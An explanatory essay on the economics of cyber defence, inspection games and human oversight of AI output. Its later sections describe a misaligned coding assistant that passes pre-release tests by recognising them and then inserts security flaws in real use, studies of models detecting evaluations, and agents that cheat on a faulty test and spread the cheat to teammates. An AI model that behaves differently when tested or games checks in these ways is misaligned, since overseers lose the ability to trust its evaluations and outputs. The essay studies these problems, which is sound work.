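The 37% ceiling can fail even if attackers don't respond to the firm's defences. Suppose a firm would lose 1 million dollars in a breach and faces 1,000 varied attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success. A breach is 95% likely, so the expected loss is 950,000 dollars. If each layer of defence costs 100,000 dollars and fails 43% of the time, the firm does best to buy four. They cut the breach risk to about 10% and cost 400,000 dollars, or 42% of the expected loss. The first layer reduces the risk by 23 percentage points and the second by 30, whereas Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. For one of their families of breach functions, they find that a firm should spend nothing on protecting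 extremely vulnerable information.

In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) let the attacker decide how many attempts to buy after seeing the defence. As in Herley's profit condition, attacking stops paying once an attempt's chance of success is below about c/G, where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the gain from a success. Suppose a success is worth 100,000 dollars and each attempt has a 1% chance. At 1,000 dollars per attempt, the attacker at best breaks even on average. At 100 dollars, the attacker buys about 230 attempts and gets in 90% of the time. At 1 dollar, the attacker buys about 690 attempts and gets in 99.9% of the time, for less than 700 dollars.

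The defender can restore deterrence by adding layers until p^n falls below c/G. If each layer fails 43% of the time, this takes nine layers when an attempt costs 100 dollars, 14 at 1 dollar and 20 at 1 cent. At 1 dollar per attempt, a defence has to work more than 99.999% of the time to make attacking it unprofitable. If attempts cost nothing, it would be worth attacking any defence that ever failed. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a population of agents that copy successful strategies.

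Ebel and Mitra find that defenders should generally spend substantially more than the Gordon-Loeb rule recommends. They also find that a moderate increase in defence can provoke more attacks, because the attacker needs more attempts to win the same prize. Only a larger increase makes the attacker give up, so a moderate one may be the worst choice.

### Attacks that wear defences down

Ebel and Mitra's attacker can buy more attempts but not better ones. In the contest model of Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker's investment in AI both strengthens attacks and makes the existing defences less effective, for instance by finding ways to evade a detector. The breach probability is

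q₀ · h / (q₀ · h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D))

where q₀ is the breach probability before either side invests in AI, h is the factor by which AI strengthens attacks, and D is the strength of the defender's AI. D rises with the defender's investment and falls with the attacker's.

If a system starts with a breach probability of 20%, a defence of strength 4 reduces it to 4.8%. The probability rises to 9.1% if the attacker then doubles the strength of attacks, and to 14.3% if the attacker's investment also halves the defence's strength. Bono calls the share of effectiveness that the defence has lost, here 50%, the adversarial discount. A larger defence gives the attacker more to erode, so the defender's spending can encourage the attacker to invest.

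The limit test gives a clear answer if further investment by the attacker only erodes defences. In the formula Bono uses for illustration, their effectiveness is proportional to 1/(1 + βa) for an investment of a. In equilibrium, D is then proportional to the attacker's unit cost divided by the defender's. If both costs fall a hundredfold, D stays at 4 and the breach probability at 4.8%, which is a ratio result. If only the attacker's cost falls a hundredfold, D drops to 0.04 and the breach probability returns to 19%, as if the defender had hardly invested. The ratio result disappears if the attacker's investment also makes attacks stronger without limit, because the breach probability then approaches 100% even when both costs fall together.

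Bono's main result concerns a defender with many systems to protect. Warning signals from each system, such as unusual logins, are useful only if someone processes them. If a fixed team of analysts covers N systems, each system gets 1/N of the team's capacity. The defender can make up for this if a warning on one system helps detect attacks on the others. The results below are for 100 systems, a starting breach probability of 20% and a defence that would have strength 4 on a single system.

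| Usefulness of a signal on other systems | Strength of defence on each system | Breach probability for each system | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 19.4% | 19 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 14.8% | 15 |
| 100% | 4 | 4.8% | 5 |

Bono proves that with full sharing, the effect of an extra unit of attack relative to an extra unit of defence does not depend on the number of systems. With no sharing, the defence on each system becomes worthless as the number of systems grows. Full sharing therefore prevents an organisation's growth from making its defence worthless, but it does not keep total harm constant. Even with full sharing, attackers breach at least one of the 100 systems 99% of the time, and 200 systems would suffer twice as many breaches.

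Automated reasoning could also make sharing unnecessary. Bono includes a parameter for how thinly the defender has to spread its processing capacity. It is high when analysts' attention is the limit and close to zero when automation can process signals from each new system with little extra effort. When it is close to zero, each system keeps its full protection even without sharing. Sharing therefore matters most where people still have to judge the warnings.

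These proofs cover a single defender. Bono's separate proof that the contest has only one equilibrium has a gap, because it lets the attacker anticipate the defender's response even though the two choose simultaneously. For many defenders, Bono offers an argument, acknowledged as informal, that each firm spends too much on its own protection, partly to divert attackers to other firms, and too little on sharing signals, because most of the benefit goes to others.

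The first half of this argument depends on attackers having to choose between targets. If attempts cost almost nothing, an attacker can try everyone, and one firm's stronger defences no longer divert attacks to its neighbours. The second half doesn't depend on the cost of attacking and seems more likely to hold. However, shared signals can only help customers detect what an attacker does after corrupting a supplier's software. They cannot prevent the original compromise.

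### Whether deterrence stays affordable

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, have the defender commit its budget first. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for a vulnerability. The defender finds and neutralises the vulnerability at rate m, and if the attacker finds it first, repairs the damage at rate μ. With search effort a, the attacker's discovery rate is r · a. Each unit of effort costs c, and a compromise is worth v per unit of time. The attacker's expected profit is

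(v/μ) · r · a/(r · a + m) − c · a

The first fraction is the value of a compromise until the defender repairs it, and the second is the chance of winning the race. The first unit of effort brings in at most v · r/(m · μ), so the attacker does not search at all if

m · μ ≥ v · r/c

The defender can meet this condition by finding vulnerabilities faster, repairing damage faster, or both. As c goes to zero, the right-hand side grows without limit. If raising the discovery rate by one unit costs κ and raising the repair rate by one unit costs η, the cheapest deterrent costs 2√(κ · η · v · r/c), less a fixed saving for the defences already in place. A hundredfold fall in the attacker's search cost therefore makes deterrence roughly ten times as expensive. In the model with independent layers, the same fall required only five or six more layers. The difference arises because each layer multiplies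 the attacker's chances by a fraction, whereas spending on discovery raises m by a fixed amount per dollar.

Deterrence is worth buying only if it costs less than living with attacks. Let L be the defender's loss per unit of time during a compromise. Unless repair is extremely cheap, deterrence is the best choice only when

κ ≤ L · c/(2 · v · r)

The condition still holds if the defender's cost of discovery falls in proportion to the attacker's cost of search, so this result also depends on the ratio of the two costs. The table uses the illustrative values from Majumdar and Chavan's experiments (v = 4, r = 1, L = 8, and existing discovery and repair rates of 1), with the cost of repair fixed at 1.

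| Attacker's search cost | Defender's discovery cost | Defender's best choice | Chance of compromise | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Deter, with m = 2 and μ = 2 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Deter, with m = 200 and μ = 2 | 0% | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | Tolerate attacks, with m = 1 and μ = 2.8 | 92% | 4.4 |

In the second row, the defender can still afford deterrence, even though repair is no cheaper. In the third, deterrence would cost 38, so the defender accepts that attackers will usually get in and pays to remove them sooner. Majumdar and Chavan found the same shift in an experiment with different defence costs. At the lowest attack cost they tried, all the additional money went to repair. The expected time under compromise was 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who could improve only discovery.

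The Gordon-Loeb rule would mislead the defender in the first row. Without further investment, the expected loss is 4, so the rule would cap spending at about 1.5. But the best choice is to spend 2, because that stops the attacker from searching at all.

Whether defenders' costs can fall as fast as attackers' depends partly on how many attacks each repair blocks. Majumdar and Chavan focus mainly on AI assistants, which attackers can manipulate with endless variations of a prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks and each round of testing picks one at random. If each repair blocks only the attack that was picked, blocking them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. Both figures hold only if later updates never undo a repair, which is a strong assumption because further training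 can weaken a model's safeguards. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the assistant accepts longer conversations, testing can eventually find each attack while always leaving others open.

The rate m in this model counts only vulnerabilities that the defender has neutralised, so κ includes the cost of both finding and repairing them. For open-source software, where repair lags far behind discovery, κ has probably fallen much less than the cost of finding vulnerabilities.

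## Inspection when checking costs almost nothing

Tax auditors, food inspectors and companies that test AI systems before release all deal with someone who may break a rule if nobody is looking. Checking every case has usually been too expensive, so they check some and rely on the risk of discovery to deter the rest. Economists model this as an inspection game, in which cheaper checking makes violations rarer but does not make the inspector check more often.

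### Why the rate of checking stays the same

Suppose a check costs the inspector c, and catching a violation saves L. A violator gains b if the inspector does not check and pays F if caught, while someone who complies gains and pays nothing. If the inspector checked every case, nobody would violate and the checks would waste money. If the inspector never checked, everyone would violate. The stable outcome is therefore a mixed equilibrium. Let x be the probability of a violation and y the probability of a check. A check saves x · L on average, so the inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when

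x = c/L

A violation brings (1 − y) · b − y · F on average, so the violator is indifferent when

y = b/(b + F)

With L at 1,000 dollars, b at 100 and F at 300, the averages for 1,000 cases are:

| Cost of a check | Violations | Checks | Violations caught | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 250 | 25 | $25,000 |
| $10 | 10 | 250 | 2.5 | $2,500 |
| $1 | 1 | 250 | 0.25 | $250 |

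If the cost of a check fell from 100 dollars to 1 and violators didn't change their behavior, each check would still save 100 dollars on average, so the inspector would check every case. Potential violators expect this and violate less, until only one case in 1,000 is a violation and a check saves an average of 1 dollar, the same as it costs. The inspector still checks a quarter of cases because the violator's gain and penalty have not changed, and that rate is just enough to make violating unprofitable.

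The violation rate is c/L, where c is the cost of checking and L is the damage from a violation. Easier reasoning lowers c but not L, so the rate falls. If violations also become easier to plan, the inspector checks more often and the rate stays at c/L. Violations therefore fall towards zero even when reasoning gets easier for both sides.

When a check costs 100 dollars, one check in ten finds a violation, and when it costs 1 dollar, only one in 1,000 does. A manager could easily misread the lower rate as a reason to cut the checks, which would bring the violations back.

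The equilibrium violation rate, c/L, does not depend on the penalty F, so a harsher penalty only lets the inspector check less. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers instead of calculating odds. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour or the other. Crime is more likely to die out under heavy penalties, or under penalties only slightly larger than the gain from the crime, than under intermediate ones. If inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty does not affect the outcome. Crime then dies out if it starts above c/L and takes over if it starts below, because inspectors who find little crime give up inspecting. By that rule, a very low c should help, since almost any initial crime rate is above a threshold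 close to zero.

These results assume that a check always finds the violation. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a more general game in which a check catches a violator only with probability λ. In the example above, violations then occur at rate c/(λL) and checks at rate b/(λ(b + F)). If λ is 50%, the inspector has to check half of all cases. If λ is below 25%, the required rate is over 100%, so even checking every case does not deter anyone. Making checks free does not help in that case, so an inspector should worry more about violators using cheap reasoning to hide their violations than to plan them.

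### Paying to simulate an agent

Someone who deals with an AI agent may be able to run a copy of it first and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay for such a simulation. In its main example, Alice is considering whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the system and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she declines and neither gains anything.

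Bobble then shares enough source code for Alice to simulate the system for 7,000 dollars. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice gains 25(1 − d) − 100d on average if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates first, because she walks away if the copy defects. These are equal when d is 7%. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating. It earns 150 by defecting, but only if Alice trusts blindly, so it is indifferent between the two when she trusts blindly one time in six. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. On average, she gains 16,250 dollars and Bobble gains 25,000.

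This is the inspection game again. A simulation costs Alice c = 7 and saves her L = 100 if it reveals a defection, so Bobble defects with probability c/L = 7/100. Compared with cooperating, an undetected defection gains Bobble b = 125 and a detected one costs it F = 25, so Alice simulates with probability 125/150. If the price of a simulation falls to 0.07 (70 dollars), Bobble defects only 0.07% of the time, but Alice still simulates five times in six. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, except at a finite number of threshold prices, a change in the price alters only the simulated player's behaviour.

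Alice's example has such a threshold at 20,000 dollars. Above that price, simulation is not worth buying and she walks away, so a drop below it can make a deal possible. But she may still walk away at any lower price. For example, if she is certain that Bobble will defect, a simulation is not worth even one dollar to her.

How cheap simulation affects the players depends on the game:

- In trust games, where the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player cannot rely on the other, a sufficiently cheap simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both.
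- In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. For example, a player who must guess a number the other has picked would always win.
- Where cooperation needs privacy, both players can lose. Suppose two partners start a business and one of them protects her share of the profits with a password. Guessing it is hopeless, so the other partner doesn't try. If he could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money, and she would refuse to start the business.

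The option to simulate can even hurt the player who has it. In another of the paper's examples, the simulated player can insist on the outcome she prefers because she knows the simulator will see this and give way. Her payoff rises from 1 to 2, and the simulator's falls from 2 to 1.

All of this assumes that a simulation reveals the exact action the agent will take. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) let the agent use random numbers that nobody can predict, so Alice learns only how likely it is to take each action. In this version, cooperation brings each side 20,000 dollars, and a defection moves 100,000 from Alice to the agent's owner, Bob. Alice would trust an agent that always cooperates, but she would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time. Bob can keep lowering the probability of cooperation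 to 83.3%, where trusting the agent brings her nothing on average. The simulation is then not worth its price, so Alice walks away without buying it. This happens at every price above zero, so cheaper reasoning does not solve the problem.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can partly trust the agent, for instance by using a more secure bank that reduces both the possible profit and the possible theft. If Bob's agent cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches to partial trust. That is worse for Bob, so he doesn't go below 88%, and Alice can profit from full trust. He also sometimes sends an agent that always defects, but does so less often as simulation takes fewer resources. Unpredictable agents help where cooperation needs privacy, because simulating an agent can't reveal a password it generates at random.

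### Agents that recognise a test

A simulation is informative only if the agent behaves the same way in it as in reality. The 2023 paper lists this assumption among its limitations and warns that it may become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. Companies that test AI systems before release also rely on it.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests, releases it if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant, with goals its developer did not intend, wants to insert security flaws after release. If it can't tell tests from real use, it does best to insert a flaw about one time in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and inserts about ten flaws if it does. With 100,000 tests, the best rate would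 be one in 100,000. The chance of passing would still be 37%, but the expected number of flaws after release would fall to 0.1. Running many more tests is therefore very valuable if the assistant can't tell tests from real use, although the extra tests reduce the damage rather than catch more misaligned systems.

If the assistant always recognises a test, it passes any number of them whatever its intentions. Tests can be nearly as uninformative when it recognises only some real tasks. Suppose that 1% of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test, and the other 99% look just like tests. With 1,000 tests ahead of it, a misaligned assistant does best to behave well until it sees an unmistakable sign of real use. It then inserts about 100 flaws, and running 100 times as many tests doesn't change that number. If instead some tests are recognisable but no real tasks are, the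 assistant still has to take risks on the inputs it can't identify, so more tests can affect its chance of being caught.

Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six open-weight models on test questions and on messages from real users. Given one prompt of each kind, their measure correctly identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this recognition, so reading the answers is a poor way to detect it. However, the test prompts came from well-known benchmarks, and a realistic test would probably be harder to distinguish from an ordinary conversation.

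Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased while it was training o3 and newer models for capability, so companies may be producing it unintentionally.

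The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real tasks at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a scheming model would try to do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did change the results, and a wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one. The models seem to have responded to what they thought the tester wanted.

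A small experiment on a newer model found something closer to the theorists' worry. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one test saying that the test measured behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single test environment. Anthropic's audits of the related Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for recent models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

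These studies show that behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use, though none shows a model that behaves well in tests in order to do harm after release. Running more tests can't correct for that difference. A million tests would measure behaviour in tests very precisely and could still give the wrong figure for real use. Making tests more realistic should help, and cheap reasoning can do some of that work, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that more capable systems will also be better at spotting a fake test.

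Cheaper checks also give companies the alternative of inspecting what the agent does in real use. An agent's ability to recognise tests doesn't help it if the inspector checks its real work. This brings back the ordinary inspection game, with its existing limits. The check must be able to detect the harm, and must do so early enough to prevent it.

### Rare checks and heavy penalties

Ishikawa and Fontanari trace the economic study of law enforcement to Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that raising a fine costs society almost nothing, while catching more offenders requires spending on police and courts. If offenders care only about the average punishment, a government can save money by checking rarely and fining heavily. Suppose an offence earns the offender 100 dollars, which they keep even if caught. Checking everyone and fining offenders 100 dollars deters it just as well as checking 1%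 of people and fining offenders 10,000 dollars. The table compares the two policies for a million people who all obey the law, when 1% of checks wrongly accuse someone.

| | Check everyone, fine $100 | Check 1%, fine $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at $100 per check | $100 million | $1 million |
| Total cost at 1 cent per check | $10,000 | $100 |
| Innocent people fined | 10,000 | 100 |
| Total fines they pay | $1 million | $1 million |

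At 100 dollars per check, the heavy fine saves 99 million dollars. At one cent per check, it saves 9,900 dollars, which is too little to outweigh the familiar objections to heavy fines. Many offenders can't pay 10,000 dollars, so the fine deters them less than calculated. Someone who already faces the maximum penalty for a small offence has no reason to avoid a larger one. An innocent person fined 10,000 dollars suffers far more than one fined 100. With nearly free checks, Becker's reasoning therefore supports frequent checks and light penalties.

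The inspection game leads to a similar conclusion, although Becker's government can commit to a rate of checking and the inspector cannot. Raising F from 300 to 3,900 dollars reduces the inspector's rate of checking from 25% to 2.5%, which saves a lot of money if a check costs 100 dollars but very little if it costs a cent.

However, checking everyone produces 100 times as many false accusations. If each takes 500 dollars' worth of human time to hear, the hearings cost 5 million dollars under universal checking and 50,000 under rare checking. Rare checking is then much cheaper again, so Becker's argument still holds, with the hearing as the expensive step instead of the check. A second machine check could remove most of the false accusations before anyone has to hear them, but only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

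### Lenders who audit only on default

Robert Townsend used costly checking in 1979 to explain why so many loans take the form of debt. Only the borrower knows how much a business has earned, and the lender has to pay for an audit to find out. If repayments depended on unaudited reports, the borrower would always report whatever earnings led to the smallest payment. So the repayment has to be fixed whenever there is no audit. The lender audits only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, and then takes whatever the business has earned, as in an ordinary debt contract with bankruptcy.

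Suppose a business earns 60,000 or 200,000 dollars with equal probability, and a lender wants 100,000 back on average. If an audit costs 10,000, a debt of 150,000 gives the lender that average. In a bad year, the lender takes the 60,000 and spends 10,000 of it on the audit. The borrower keeps 50,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or 25,000 on average. A contract that gave the lender a fixed share of earnings would need an audit every year and leave the borrower 20,000 on average.

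If audits are free, a debt of 140,000 and a 77% share for the lender both leave the borrower 30,000 on average. The borrower keeps either 60,000 or nothing under the debt, and about 46,000 or 14,000 under the share, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk. In Townsend's model, there is then no longer a reason to prefer debt, and the better contract is to audit every year and tie repayments to what the business earned.

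Debt may survive because it rewards effort, which this model leaves out and an audit of earnings does not reveal. Once the debt is paid, the borrower keeps every additional dollar, whereas under the sharing contract the borrower keeps only 23 cents of it. A free audit is also worth very little if the borrower can easily produce convincing false accounts. And a lender who reads the books all year learns about the borrower's customers and plans, which some borrowers would pay extra to avoid.

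### False accusations and inspectors with other motives

Cheap checks make violations rare, so a larger share of accusations are false. If one case in 1,000 is a violation and 1% of checks on innocent people go wrong, 1,000 checks produce about one correct accusation and ten false ones. If each false accusation does 1,000 dollars of harm and the inspector takes this into account, checking an innocent person costs 10 dollars on average, on top of the price of the check. With L at 1,000 dollars, violations then settle at about 1% even if the check itself is free, compared with 0.1% for error-free checks at a dollar each. Reducing violations further requires more accurate checks rather than cheaper ones.

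The basic game also assumes that the inspector gains from a check only by uncovering violations. Suppose each check also gives the inspector information worth 5 dollars, perhaps about a business rival or a political opponent. When a check costs 100 dollars, the inspector still checks 25% of cases, and violations fall only slightly, from 10% to 9.5%. When a check costs 1 dollar, the information alone is worth more than the check, so the inspector checks everyone even if nobody violates. Herley's profit condition works the same way for criminals.

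Nobody violates the rule in that outcome, which looks like a success if the rule is good. But total inspection enforces outdated and unjust rules just as thoroughly, including those people could once ignore because nobody had time to enforce them. It can also discourage legitimate activity, as with the business partner who stayed away because she could not keep a password secret.

One safeguard is to limit what a check reveals. A machine could read a company's complete accounts and report only whether they contain a violation, whereas a human auditor would learn everything else in them too. The inspector would not receive the information worth 5 dollars, and the rate of checking would return to 25%. This works only if the inspector cannot change what the machine reports, so someone else has to control the machine.

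## Human review as the remaining limit on oversight

If a machine reads a company's accounts, someone still has to check that it reads them correctly. A reviewer who needs five minutes per document can judge about 90 in a working day. If AI systems raise the number of documents to 9,000 a day, the reviewer can judge only 1% of them.

### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on the asymmetry between producing work and checking it. They rank all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest, with positions i from 0 to 1. The cost of having a machine do a task is

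c_A = i/K

where K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge. The cost of having a person verify the result is

c_H = w · t/S

where w is the wage, t is the time before an error would show itself, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment can look sound for years. A long delay is expensive because the checker remains responsible for the outcome until the truth comes out. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how things will end.

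Firms automate a task if c_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify it if c_H is below B, the most they will pay for a check. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The shares below assume that people can afford to check half of all tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Share if machines can do 20% of tasks | Share if 60% | Share if all |
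|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 40% | 20% | 0% |

As K grows without limit, machines take over every task, but the share of work that is both automated and checkable can never exceed the share people can afford to check. Cheaper reasoning does not raise that ceiling, because c_H does not depend on K.

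Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger as a "measurability gap", the share of tasks machines can do minus the share people can check. In the table's three cases, this gap is −30, 10 and 50 percentage points. A tenth of all tasks are already in the risk zone in the first case, but the model would show AI systems not drifting from human intentions, because its equation for drift counts only positive gaps.

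The cost of checking may even rise. People gain experience by doing routine work, which machines take over first. In the model, halving people's practice eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of each check. The cost doubles only if wages stay fixed. In an extension where wages rise faster than experience, an experienced checker costs more per task than a novice, so less practice lowers the cost of each check.

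Catalini and colleagues assume the asymmetry between the two costs rather than derive it. The asymmetry is partly a matter of definition, because they count a check as execution instead of verification once it becomes a routine measurement, such as an automated software test. Human verification therefore consists of the checks that machines cannot yet do. They also recognise that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. The severity of the bottleneck therefore depends on how much checking people can turn into reusable tests, which is also the condition for Klein and Wieczorek's favourable case.

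### Why a firm would skip the check

In this model, a firm that cannot afford to check a task may still profit from automating it. Suppose each output earns the firm $4 after production costs, and 1% of outputs have a fault that causes $500 of harm, an average of $5 per output. A human check costs $2 and catches every fault.

| | Firm's profit per output if it pays for all harm | Firm's profit if it pays for 10% | Net benefit to society |
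|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | −$1.00 | $3.50 | −$1.00 |
| Checked | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

A firm that pays for all the harm will check its work. If it pays for less than 40% of the harm, it earns more by skipping the checks.

That threshold applies only if the firm can hire as many reviewers as it needs. If it has only ten, they can check 900 outputs a day and earn the firm 1,800 dollars, while a machine could produce 100,000 outputs a day. If the firm bears half the harm, each unchecked output still earns it 1.50 dollars, so it will sell the other 99,100 unchecked. Unchecked sales stop being profitable only when the firm bears 80% of the harm. Liability therefore has to be stricter to have the same effect when reviewers are scarce.

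Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance for this reason. They add that firms would still underinvest in verification, because what one firm learns about faults and how to find them also helps its competitors.

### What a few hundred checks can show

Catalini and colleagues expect that human reviewers will have to work from samples, and that the verified share of machine output will shrink towards zero as volume grows. But a tiny sample can reveal a great deal. If a share p of outputs is faulty, the chance that n randomly drawn outputs are all sound is

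(1 − p)^n

If 1% of outputs are faulty, the chance that 300 random checks find no fault is 4.9%. So if 300 random checks find no fault, the fault rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, n clean checks put the rate below about 3/n. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of outputs, so 300 checks give the same bound for a billion outputs as for 100,000.

| Checks, all clean | Fault rate is below | Human time at five minutes each | Faults that could remain in a billion outputs |
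|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 250,000 hours | 1,000 |

Human spot checks can therefore still control average quality, and they can deter carelessness if faults are penalized, as in the inspection game, but they cannot control rare disasters. If one output in a million causes a billion dollars of damage, the average loss is 1,000 dollars per output, but a sample of 300 has only a 0.03% chance of including a disastrous one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to check about 3 million outputs. At five minutes each, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years, which is too long to spend on each new system.

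The volume of output also matters when the concern is the total number of faults. If output grows a thousandfold, the same 300 checks still show a fault rate below 1%, but a thousand times as many faults could remain. Keeping the number of possible faults constant would require a thousand times as many checks.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half of the faults, 300 clean checks show that the true rate is below 2%. If a fault takes years to appear, they may notice none. The result applies only to the outputs the sample came from, and next month's outputs may have a higher fault rate.

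Machine checkers could greatly reduce the human work. Suppose people check 3,000 outputs and find no dangerous faults, which indicates that fewer than one output in 1,000 has one. They also prepare 3,000 examples of such faults, and an AI checker catches them all, so it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. Together, these results imply with at least 90% confidence that fewer than one output in a million has a dangerous fault that gets past the checker, since each result has a 5% chance of being wrong. People handle 6,000 cases instead of 3 million, but the prepared faults must resemble the ones that occur in practice.

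### When checkers share blind spots

Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers will give false confidence. In their model, the cost of an AI check falls towards zero as computing grows, so people appear able to verify everything. But if an AI system and its checker learned from similar data, the checker is likely to accept the system's mistakes. The model represents this as a large penalty on alignment, and the authors assume its size.

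Later measurements show that the overlap is considerable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges (five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways) choose the better of two answers where the right choice was known. The correlation between two judges' errors, which would be 0 if they were independent and 1 if they were identical, averaged ρ = 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as n correlated ones is

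n/(1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

For the ten judges, this comes to about 3.5. As judging gets cheaper, n can grow without limit, but the result never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.21, a million judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. For three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the correlation was 0.56, so any number of similar judges would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

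Correlation matters in the same way when checkers look for faults. If two checkers each miss 5% of faults and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, 2.9% get past both, so adding the second checker cuts missed faults by less than half.

More diverse checkers could help, but choosing models from different companies may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Google models. Leading models and small open-weight ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. This diversity helps only if it outweighs the loss of skill. On a general test, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared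 with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. The study could not identify the cause, but disagreement among the human raters who supplied the right answers may explain part of the overlap.

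The stronger reply is to test checkers on cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the checkers are and which mistakes they share. A firm can then measure how often all its checkers miss the same fault instead of assuming that their errors are independent. People need time to prepare the examples, but the firm can reuse them, so the time required does not grow with the volume of output. The firm can also detect some errors without known answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that if a model's answers include both a claim and its negation, one of them must be wrong. But a mistake that all the models make consistently will pass this test, and a set of known answers covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include.

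### Faults that spread from one agent to another

Catching bad work does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

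One experiment added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This suggests that AI systems can check each other, at least when the violation is clear. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat.

The spread of cheating also limits what a sample can show. In networks of 256 agents where Vaid had planted one cheater, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. A reviewer's estimate from the first of these rounds would soon have been badly outdated. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

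Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

### Debate and its budget of human questions

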